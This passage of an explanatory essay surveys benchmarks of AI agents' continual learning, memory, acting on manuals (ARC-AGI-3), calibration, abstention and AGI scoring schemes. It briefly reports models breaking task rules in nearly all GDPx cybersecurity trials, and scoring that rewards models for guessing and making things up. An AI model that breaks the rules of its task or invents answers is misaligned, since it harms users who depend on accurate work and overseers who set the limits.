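Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a way of carrying experience forward. None of them changed the model's weights. These are the results in the paper, averaged over the six tasks, with the cost of one run through all of them:

| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
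| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
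| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | 15.2 |

Keeping the full history came first on both measures, while ACE cost the most and gained about a third as much. The margins of error for the top three overlap, so their order could easily change. The fairest comparison is between systems that use the same model. With GPT-5.4, ACE and the notepad gained less than half as much as the full history, but Mem0 matched it in both gain and cost. The results therefore count against some memory systems but not against memory systems in general.

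A gain of 25.4% means that experience closed about a quarter of the gap between the system's starting level and the maximum. This figure somewhat understates what the agents learned, because the maximum is sometimes unattainable. In the database task, reaching the maximum requires answering every question correctly without making any queries.

Almost half of the winning system's gain came from one task, sales forecasting. Applying the formula to the paper's per-task figures gives a normalised gain of 71% on sales forecasting, 23–25% on radio monitoring, bug fixing and the database, 7% on patient studies and 3% on poker. In the sales task, the agent sees only last year's figures for one store, but it can keep files from year to year, including old sales data, its own code and the statistical models it has fitted. Much of the gain there probably comes from having more data to fit, which is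 useful but is closer to keeping good records than to getting better at forecasting.

Five of the twelve systems won less at poker with experience than without it. The worst case was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, which won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it started every hand afresh and 115 when it had its notes. On patient studies, the same system had the highest gain of all twelve but also the lowest reward, because it had done even worse without experience. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without the reward. Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline without experience only once, so some of the smaller gains and losses may be noise.

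The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives different values from the paper. On 25 November 2026, it listed the winning system with a reward of 19.6% and a gain of 24.1%, the same gain as Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7 had a reward of 18.3%, compared with 10.2% in the paper. The raw scores for radio monitoring are identical in both, so the differences may come from how the scores are scaled. The leaderboard still had only the original twelve systems, without Claude Fable 5 or any other later model.

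A separate test does cover newer models. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks of five levels each, with later levels building on work from earlier ones. The agents keep notes and skills from task to task while their weights stay fixed. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, but it passed only 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second attempt, and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that fails a level also loses the levels after it. These total scores combine what an agent learned along the way with what it could do from the start.

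### Holding on to wrong beliefs

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly form a wrong belief early on and keep it even after feedback that their answers are wrong, though they don't say how often this happens. It is especially harmful after a change such as the database migration, because the belief may have been correct for the first twenty questions. Richter and Singer found that people often fail to revise their understanding too, but a person who got three prices wrong in a row would probably go back and check the columns.

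Stored memories can make this problem worse. In an agent with fixed weights, new notes don't overwrite old ones, but Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that the conflict behind catastrophic forgetting remains, because old and new experiences compete for space in a limited context. If Mem0 has thirty statements about the old database and two about the new one, the ten it fetches could well all be out of date.

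The paper's two detailed examples show other ways of failing. In the sales task, an agent with a score of 0.945 decided it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York. It changed its forecast to about 228 a year for five years and scored 0.936. It then decided it had predicted too few, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. The feedback was a single number for 75 predictions, so the agent had little reason to attribute its score to the bed forecast either time. Asawa objects that the agent went back to a high forecast instead of combining the two rounds of evidence and choosing a forecast in between.

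In the second example, from the patient studies, the agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the fifteenth dataset didn't include the traits that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had measured those traits, and the agent had a notepad for carrying forward what it learned, but it didn't recognise that its earlier experience applied. It decided that the definitions belonged to some other study and gave all 28 groups the same estimates, which scored almost nothing.

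To separate these problems, the researchers split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change in a task, when the agent has only its older experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems, where the agent has already had some feedback on the new situation. Notes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the most stability, while the full history and Claude Code gave the most plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both showed almost no stability.

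Those last two results are less damning than they sound. Each part is weighted by its number of problems, and very few problems are the first after a change. In the database task, only the first question of each half counts towards stability, and the first question overall can't show any benefit from experience. A system could therefore remember a lot and still have a stability score near zero.

### When is experience worth keeping?

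Most work isn't a series of closely related problems, and experience from one job may be useless or misleading in the next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studies this by controlling how the tasks in a sequence relate to one another. Some sequences are designed so that solutions, evidence or working methods from early tasks can be reused in later ones. In others, called naive, nothing guarantees that earlier work will help. The tasks involve coding, online research and language reasoning.

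Shu and colleagues score agents on a first pass through the tasks, on a second pass and on tasks they haven't practised. The three scores roughly measure how well an agent picks up new experience (plasticity), whether it keeps the benefit (stability) and whether the benefit carries over to other problems (generalisation).

The naive sequences did little to separate good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in plasticity. On naive sequences and unpractised tasks, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes lowered performance. The researchers built a memory system, MemProbe, that filters out unreliable experiences before storing them, but they still conclude that the field needs better designs. *AdMem* (2026) also reports that long-term memory helps when similar situations return but can confuse an agent when they don't. A benchmark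 made up of related tasks, such as Continual Learning Bench, will therefore tend to show memory at its best.

Some memory is usually better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. Adding a specialised memory system to the harness's own notes helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Eight of those 11 involved Hermes, a harness whose built-in notes and skills were already strong. A developer with a decent notes file may gain little from buying a memory product.

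### Does a long context with good notes amount to learning?

Some researchers define learning in a way that excludes notes, search and stored memories. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* contrasts prompting, retrieval and memory with "genuine internal learning". But *Continual Learning Exam* counts any lasting change to an agent's memories or skills as learning if it is meant to improve later work. The choice of definition matters little in practice. A laboratory, for example, wants to know whether the assistant it has used for a year does the job better than a new one, and which parts it does better.

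All twelve systems in Continual Learning Bench had a positive overall gain, so experience stored outside the weights can improve later work. It can also help with tasks the agent hasn't tried before. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent that kept its model's weights fixed and wrote down lessons from its attempts at simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant. Lessons from other tasks raised its first-attempt score on a new task by 13 points, and further attempts with updated notes added 7 more.

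*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* argues that current memory systems do only half of what the brain does, storing experiences quickly but never consolidating them into general knowledge. It also offers a proof that an agent whose memory works only by retrieval can't apply an abstract rule to a case unlike anything it has stored. Such an agent would also remain vulnerable to planted false memories.

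The proof applies to memories that the agent has to find by their similarity to the current case, and the potassium example shows that this is a real weakness of retrieval. But an agent can keep a short file of general rules permanently in its context, so it never has to search for them. For example, the rule "The letter in an error code stands for the part that failed" applies to R62 even if no stored case looks like R62. Ctx2Skill produces skills files of this kind, which raised scores on CL-bench. The harder problem is that models often fail to apply a rule that is already in their context, and writing the rule down again doesn't fix that.

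Notes seem to work best for knowledge that fits into a few sentences or a piece of code, such as the meaning of a column, the command that runs the tests or a formula for sales growth. Some skills are hard to put into words. After three years, the technician can tell from the shape of a calibration curve that a lamp is about to fail, before any error code appears, but the few rules she could write down would miss most of what she sees. The harness could instead save hundreds of old curves as examples, but the model would have to compare them afresh each time, despite its weaknesses in reading charts and long contexts.

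Two results are consistent with this. In the Kalamang experiments, models learned mostly from example sentences. Lampinen and colleagues found that, for an invented procedure, extra examples kept improving the results of fine-tuning but hardly helped when given in context. Notes of any kind are probably poorly suited to a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn.

Continual Learning Bench can't settle this, because its sequences have at most 120 problems and none of the systems it tests updates its weights. Asawa warns that tasks this short may not expose the limits of keeping the full history. He prefers models designed from the start to keep changing their weights as they work, and he hopes to add such models and longer tasks to the benchmark.

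## Can models act on what they read and find out what they still need to know?

Knowledge stored in notes or weights only helps the laboratory if the model acts on it. A model that runs the analyser through its software has to let cold reagent stand for half an hour before it starts the calibration, not just explain that it should. When the knee fluid arrives, the model also has to notice that the manual doesn't cover this fluid, and find out more before running the sample.

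### Playing from the manual

Games are convenient for testing whether a text helps a program act, because the result is easy to score. In 2011, S. R. K. Branavan and colleagues presented a program that played the strategy game Civilization II with the help of the game's official manual. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) describes the full method. At each step, the program simulates 500 continuations of the game to see which actions turn out well. It also picks the sentence in the manual, out of 2,083, that seems most relevant to the current position, and uses it to favour some actions over others. The program uses the simulation results to improve both its choice of sentences and its play, so nobody has to label what the sentences mean.

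With the manual, the program won more than 65% of its games against the game's built-in opponent, 34 percentage points more than without it. Not all of this gain came from reading, because in the 2011 experiments a version given random newspaper text also won more often than the version with no text, though less often than the one with the manual. The program also relied on simulating thousands of moves, which a technician with one analyser and a waiting patient can't do.

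*SPRING* (2023) had GPT-4 play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, without any practice. It gave GPT-4 the research paper that introduced the game and had it answer nine questions about the situation before each action. Crafter has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. SPRING's score was 88% higher than that of the best program trained by trial and error, which usually takes millions of steps, but its total reward was only 5% higher. The lead in score was larger because the score favours unlocking many different achievements, even if only occasionally, and GPT-4 was much better at reaching the rare ones, such as collecting iron.

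The paper clearly helped, but GPT-4 earned two-thirds of the reward without most of it. The average reward was 12.3 with the full paper, 8.2 with only a description of the actions, and 0.5 with no text. GPT-4 also already knew a lot about such games, correctly answering 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's world in *Mars* (2024). The result also depended on the model. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that SPRING played considerably worse with GPT-4 Turbo.

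The Crafter paper also has gaps, as real manuals do. *SmartPlay* (2023) points out that it omits how much wood a crafting table needs and how much stone a furnace needs, so an agent has to discover both by trying. A text can be wrong for the situation, too. *Mars* changed the game's rules, and in one type of altered world, an agent with a description of ordinary Crafter played worse than one without it.

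### Knowing the right action and taking another

A model can know what to do and still not do it, even in a very simple problem. Suppose an agent can play three slot machines with unknown average payouts. If it always plays the machine with the best average so far, it may miss a better one that started badly or that it never tried. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", therefore gives each machine the value

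average payout so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays on that machine. After 20 plays, machine A has paid 0.60 on average over 15 plays, so its value is 1.23. Machine B has paid only 0.50, but over 5 plays, so its value is 1.59. Machine C, which the agent has never played, has an unlimited value and comes first.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. They counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest value of all the options, and as greedy if it had the highest value only among the options already tried. In the example, C is optimal and B is greedy. The model's calculations were right 87% of the time. When they were right, it still made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21%.

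*BALROG* (2024), a test with six games, found the same gap in NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game. When asked, models correctly said that eating rotten food in NetHack could be fatal, but it was still a common cause of death when they played. All the models were very far from solving NetHack, and they did worse overall when they also received images of the game.

One plausible explanation is that a question about rotten food directs the model to the relevant fact, while nothing during a game does. Models may have the same problem with documents. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 could list many of a document's requirements but still leave them out of its answer.

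Training models on the results of their own decisions can narrow this gap. Schmied and colleagues found that models trained this way explored more and acted on their reasoning more often. Developers now use this kind of training extensively on their leading models, so the gap is probably smaller in current models than results from 2024 and early 2025 suggest.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn to play a game without a manual. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of general intelligence, introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and it can press a few keys or click on a cell. It learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to find out what the keys do, which object it controls and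 what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what can be learned from the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from books is of little use.

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, ten for each game, and kept a game only if at least two people solved every level on their first attempt. This is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

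Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If people need 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%. One that needs 100 would score 1%, but the program stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people need. Reasoning between actions isn't counted. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total.

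At the release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent would get that score if it completed the first level of about one in 13 five-level games at human efficiency, and no other levels. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

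These are Astra's scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in percent, by how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Both columns come from the same model, but the harnesses differ in what they carry over between actions. With the Standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after each action and keeps only what it chose to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets long, using features that OpenAI built for its own products.

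So Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games, and much of its trouble on the Standard harness came from losing what it had worked out. The last row of the table supports this. The model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the improvement there probably came from better handling of the game's history.

Better memory isn't enough, though. OpenAI turned on much the same features for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's score on harder games. Astra must therefore also be better at finding rules and planning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses.

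Astra's score with the Standard harness is better for comparing models, because all of them work under the same conditions. Its score with the Provider Adapter, which contains no hints about the games, is more relevant to what a complete system can do, since the harness is part of the system. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, made a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge about it.

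Astra also acted efficiently on what it found. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that once frontier models understand how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people, though it had expected them to need many more actions even when they solved a game. In these games, at least, models now seem mostly able to act on what they have understood.

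High scores could partly reflect training on similar puzzles, which wouldn't reveal the rules of the private games but could teach a model which kinds of rule to expect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On a separate private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The same concern applies to Astra, which came out even later.

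ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. An analyser whose results drift even slightly from day to day would not be deterministic.

Weaker systems still struggle. In November, Banwait (2026) reported in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that an open model scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, running on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours. The first milestone winner had scored 1.21. Banwait wrote a program for these games that describes each screen to the model, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model could handle unfamiliar tasks in general.

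### Giving the agent a manual

Some researchers have also given agents written rules for ARC-AGI-3 games. On a hard level of one game, Banwait gave a model either screenshots alone or screenshots with a briefing that explained what each object did. The model spent all its actions on objects that did nothing when it had only screenshots, but cleared the level in 6 actions when it also had the briefing. This is very limited evidence, but it suggests that a model that can't discover a game's rules may still be able to act on them after reading them.

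A software company's experiment suggests the same. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that solved all 25 public games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model, then used the manuals and scored 96.42. However, the manuals covered the same games Gemini played, so it may have had little left to work out, whereas a manual for an analyser can't include a walkthrough of every fault.

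Less controlled examples come from ordinary devices and office work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asks Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model studied the source code of the keyboard's two companion apps and learned how to light each key in a chosen colour and detect turns of the knob. It then wrote six games that worked on the first try. This is one success that a blogger chose to describe, but it shows a current model finding a substitute for missing instructions and acting on it.

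GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November, shows that current agents are still far from working reliably. It sets tasks in 11 fields and allows up to eight hours per task. In the finance tasks, the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with just 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Only Gemini scored above zero in finance, and no model did in law. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the models broke at least one of the task's rules.

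These figures may understate what the models can do. According to SemiAnalysis, safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. The tasks come from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, so they have a reason to show that models still have a lot to learn. The totals also don't separate failures to find the right file from failures to use it correctly. Even so, a model that can master an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves evidently still fails at most long jobs involving many documents.

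### How sure is the model?

An agent that knows how likely it is to be wrong can decide when to act and when to look something up. This is part of what psychologists call metacognition, which means knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own knowledge and thinking. Researchers can most easily measure one part of it, calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

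Say the technician asks a model 100 questions, and it gives its confidence in each answer. It says 90% for 50 of the answers and 60% for the other 50. If 45 answers in the first group and 30 in the second are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. If only 35 in the first group are right, its accuracy there is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 points. Averaged over both groups, the calibration error is

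0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points

Good calibration alone doesn't help the technician decide which answers to check. A model that gave every answer 75% confidence and got 75% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

Pre-training gives a model a reason to be calibrated, at least in the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Suppose that in texts like the one it is reading, a certain word comes next 70% of the time. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3, its average penalty is

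−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 ≈ 0.61

If the model gives the word a probability of 0.95 instead, the average penalty rises to about 0.93, because the rare misses carry such large penalties. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency.

Later training can undo this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but much less so after the training that turned it into an assistant. That training rewards answers that people like, and people may well prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. A chatbot's statement that it is "90% sure" is generated text, and needn't match the probability the model assigns to its answer.

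### Admitting ignorance

Many tests make it worse for a model to admit that it doesn't know. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than an honest admission. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that this is a major reason why models keep making things up. Taking away a point for each wrong answer changes the calculation. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

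p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it pays to answer only if p is above 50%.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, applies this kind of scoring to factual questions, on a scale from −100 to +100. In the original version, declining to answer neither gained nor lost points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives its score on version 1.1 as 54 and concludes that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. But the score alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly. Under the original rule, a model could score 54 by getting 77% right and 23% wrong, or by getting 54% right and declining the rest. The second model would be a far safer laboratory assistant because it would give no wrong answers.

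Newer models seem to be improving. Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) reports that, by Google's own measurements, Carbon makes roughly half as many unsupported claims as Gemini 4 Argon, released weeks earlier.

A model that can recognize gaps in its memory may still miss the limits of a document. For example, it might recognize that it never learned the boiling point of an obscure chemical, yet apply a manual for blood and urine to knee fluid. AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, tests models on questions with missing information, false assumptions or no known answer. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining such questions, even in mathematics and science. A model trained on problems that always have a solution may learn to fill in missing information. All the models tested are now outdated,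 but training that rewards only right answers still gives models an incentive to answer.

### Asking before acting

A model that notices something is missing still has to work out what it is. QuestBench, a 2025 test by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives a model problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact and has it choose which question to ask. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

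Asking a useful question may be harder than solving the problem, as the knee fluid example shows. The technician can calculate a result using only the facts in front of her, but to ask a useful question she has to see that the result depends on a missing fact, such as whether a thicker fluid affects the measurement, and that the manufacturer is likely to know it.

QuestBench makes the job easier in one respect, because its format makes it clear that a question is needed. A test more like laboratory work would only instruct the model to run the sample, then check whether the model stops to ask a question. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to this. Nobody tells the agent to investigate, but it can't win without pressing keys to see what they do. Astra's results show that a model can be very good at seeking information when experiments are easy to run and it can undo its mistakes, but many experiments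 on a patient's sample use up the sample.

### Choosing what to study

The technician might decide to read about joint fluids because she suspects that more samples will come, even though nobody has asked her about them and she has no result to deliver. She has to judge which gap in her knowledge is worth filling. A model could be perfectly calibrated whenever someone asks how sure it is and still never choose a gap to fill without being asked.

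ARC-AGI-3, QuestBench and GDPx all supply the goal, so they can't test whether a model can choose its own. Some looser assignments partly test this. In one, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The model chose what to read, but for a purpose Mollick had given it, and it was not yet known whether the business would make money.

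Researchers have long tried to build curiosity into game-playing programs by rewarding them for situations they fail to predict. Random noise undermines this method because it is always unpredictable. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent learned to find the exit much more slowly because it kept earning rewards for failing to predict what the television would show.

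A model that chose its own reading by novelty could make the same mistake. Choi's Autolearn treats a passage as new if the average penalty per token is above 1.65. In a list of random serial numbers, each digit has a one-in-ten chance, so if each digit is a separate token, the lowest average penalty a model can expect is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, which is higher than the average for Choi's passages about real discoveries. By this measure alone, the serial numbers at the back of the manual would rank above the warning about cold reagent as material to study. A better measure would be how much the model expects to learn, since nobody gets better at predicting random digits. Some researchers propose a separate controller to decide what to study.

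Current models also seem to be poor at judging what is new or important in a field, so they could read a lot quickly and still choose the wrong things to read. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, based on exercises in which teams of experts used the model for biology. Anthropic found it highly capable at reviewing literature, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. For example, it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

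In a direct test, researchers would let an agent read a limited number of pages from a large library without giving it a task. They would then give it problems it hadn't been told about and compare its results with those of a copy that had read the same number of pages chosen at random.

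## How do researchers score the whole set of abilities?

Each test described so far covers one or two of the technician's six steps, and the results can't simply be added up. Some researchers have instead tried to score all of a general mind's abilities on a single scale. The best-known attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and skill of its thinking.

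They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, named after three psychologists. The theory rests on about a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for groups of scores that rise and fall together. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and gave each ability 10 points out of 100:

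| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
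| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

### Full marks for reading, none for storage

GPT-5 scores all 10 points for reading and writing, but only 3 of those are for reading comprehension. The rest are for writing, correct usage and recognising letters. One sample question is about a battery's warranty period, which a model can answer by finding a sentence in the document. Full marks here don't rule out much weaker results on harder reading, such as GPT-5's on OOLONG's long lists or GPT-5.1's on CL-bench, though a well-educated adult might do badly on those tests too.

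The storage tests check whether a system still has something after the session in which it learned it. The tester opens a new session, turns off external tools such as internet search, and asks about material from an earlier one. In most of the examples, the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences in between. The 10 points fall into three groups:

- **Associative memory (4 points).** The system links things that had no connection before, such as faces and names. It might also learn a named cipher and then use it two days later when someone mentions the name.
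- **Meaningful memory (3 points).** It remembers the gist of a film or of a new 3,000-word story, including the characters' motives, or recalls what it discussed with a user a week ago.
- **Verbatim memory (3 points).** It repeats a phone number or a limerick exactly, lists the items in a set of 10–20 words, or redraws a circuit diagram.

Most of this is easier than what the technician does with her manual. GPT-5 could surely answer questions about the 3,000-word story while it was in the context. But its weights don't change, so without outside help it retains nothing of the story in the new session and fails the easy tests as well as the hard ones.

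Hendrycks and colleagues argue that users often overlook this gap because other abilities disguise it, through workarounds they call "capability contortions". One is to keep everything in a very long context, which substitutes working memory for long-term storage. They consider this inefficient because it takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material. The other is to search a database or the internet. Search makes up for unreliable recall of what the model learned in training, but it also hides the model's lack of a growing memory of its own experiences. To fix the gap itself, they suggest something like an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

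The argument is right about what the model itself can do, but the workarounds can still be useful. On Continual Learning Bench, keeping the full history in the context produced more improvement than any other method. A system with a notes file could also repeat a phone number two days later. GPT-5's score of zero therefore depends partly on the rule about tools, and a lab that always runs its model with a memory system may care more about the score with that system included.

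### Scores for newer models

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website gives the same two scores as the paper, and there seems to be no published score for a later model. Newer models would probably gain points in several rows of the table. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a 1-point test in which the system has to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes without warning. The paper relates this test to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did very well. But a model with fixed weights can't pass the storage tests without outside help, so its total can't exceed 90.

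When Astra appeared, the argument over whether it was AGI had little to do with such scores. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived but didn't define it. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, objected to the lack of a definition but then turned to a different list of ten requirements, which came from a bet.

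Even a new score might not have settled whether AGI had arrived. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several families of AGI definitions and finds that they measure different things. Some are based on how well a system performs tasks, some on whether it has a human-like profile of abilities, and others on how efficiently it picks up new skills. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim that AGI had arrived held up only under the definitions based on task performance.

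### What the average hides

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another averages 50%, the same as a system that scores 50% on both. A total of 57% can therefore suggest that a system is more than halfway to the level of an educated adult even when it is far below halfway in some abilities.

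The geometric mean treats these two systems differently. It multiplies the scores and takes a root, here the square root because there are two of them:

√(90 × 10) = 30, but √(50 × 50) = 50

The geometric mean of ten ability scores is the tenth root of their product. GPT-5 scores zero on one ability, so its geometric mean is zero regardless of its mathematics score.

This method suits abilities that depend on one another. If a model can't retain the warning about cold reagent, understanding page 80 very well won't help the technician a month later. But a system that stores nothing can still translate a letter or explain a diagram, so a score of zero doesn't describe GPT-5 well either.

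Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore combines many kinds of mean. Both of the means above belong to a family with an adjustable number p. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still and gives the system with 90% and 10% only 18%. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. It equals the arithmetic mean if a system's scores are all the same, and falls far below it if they are uneven. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%, based on an earlier version of the scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

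Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is zero because GPT-5 has a score of zero in the set. The calculation replaces any zero with a millionth of full marks, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A replacement a thousand times smaller would halve the 16%. The 24% is less sensitive, because using a true zero would lower it only to about 22%.

As evidence for the measure, Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-5's 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are on different scales, and the comparison could easily favour the 58% on another benchmark.

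Strict averages also react strongly to small changes in the lowest scores. If GPT-5 gained a single storage point for repeating short sequences such as phone numbers, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 49%. A company could therefore greatly improve its model's geometric mean just by adding a feature that remembers such sequences.

### Weighting the abilities that matter most

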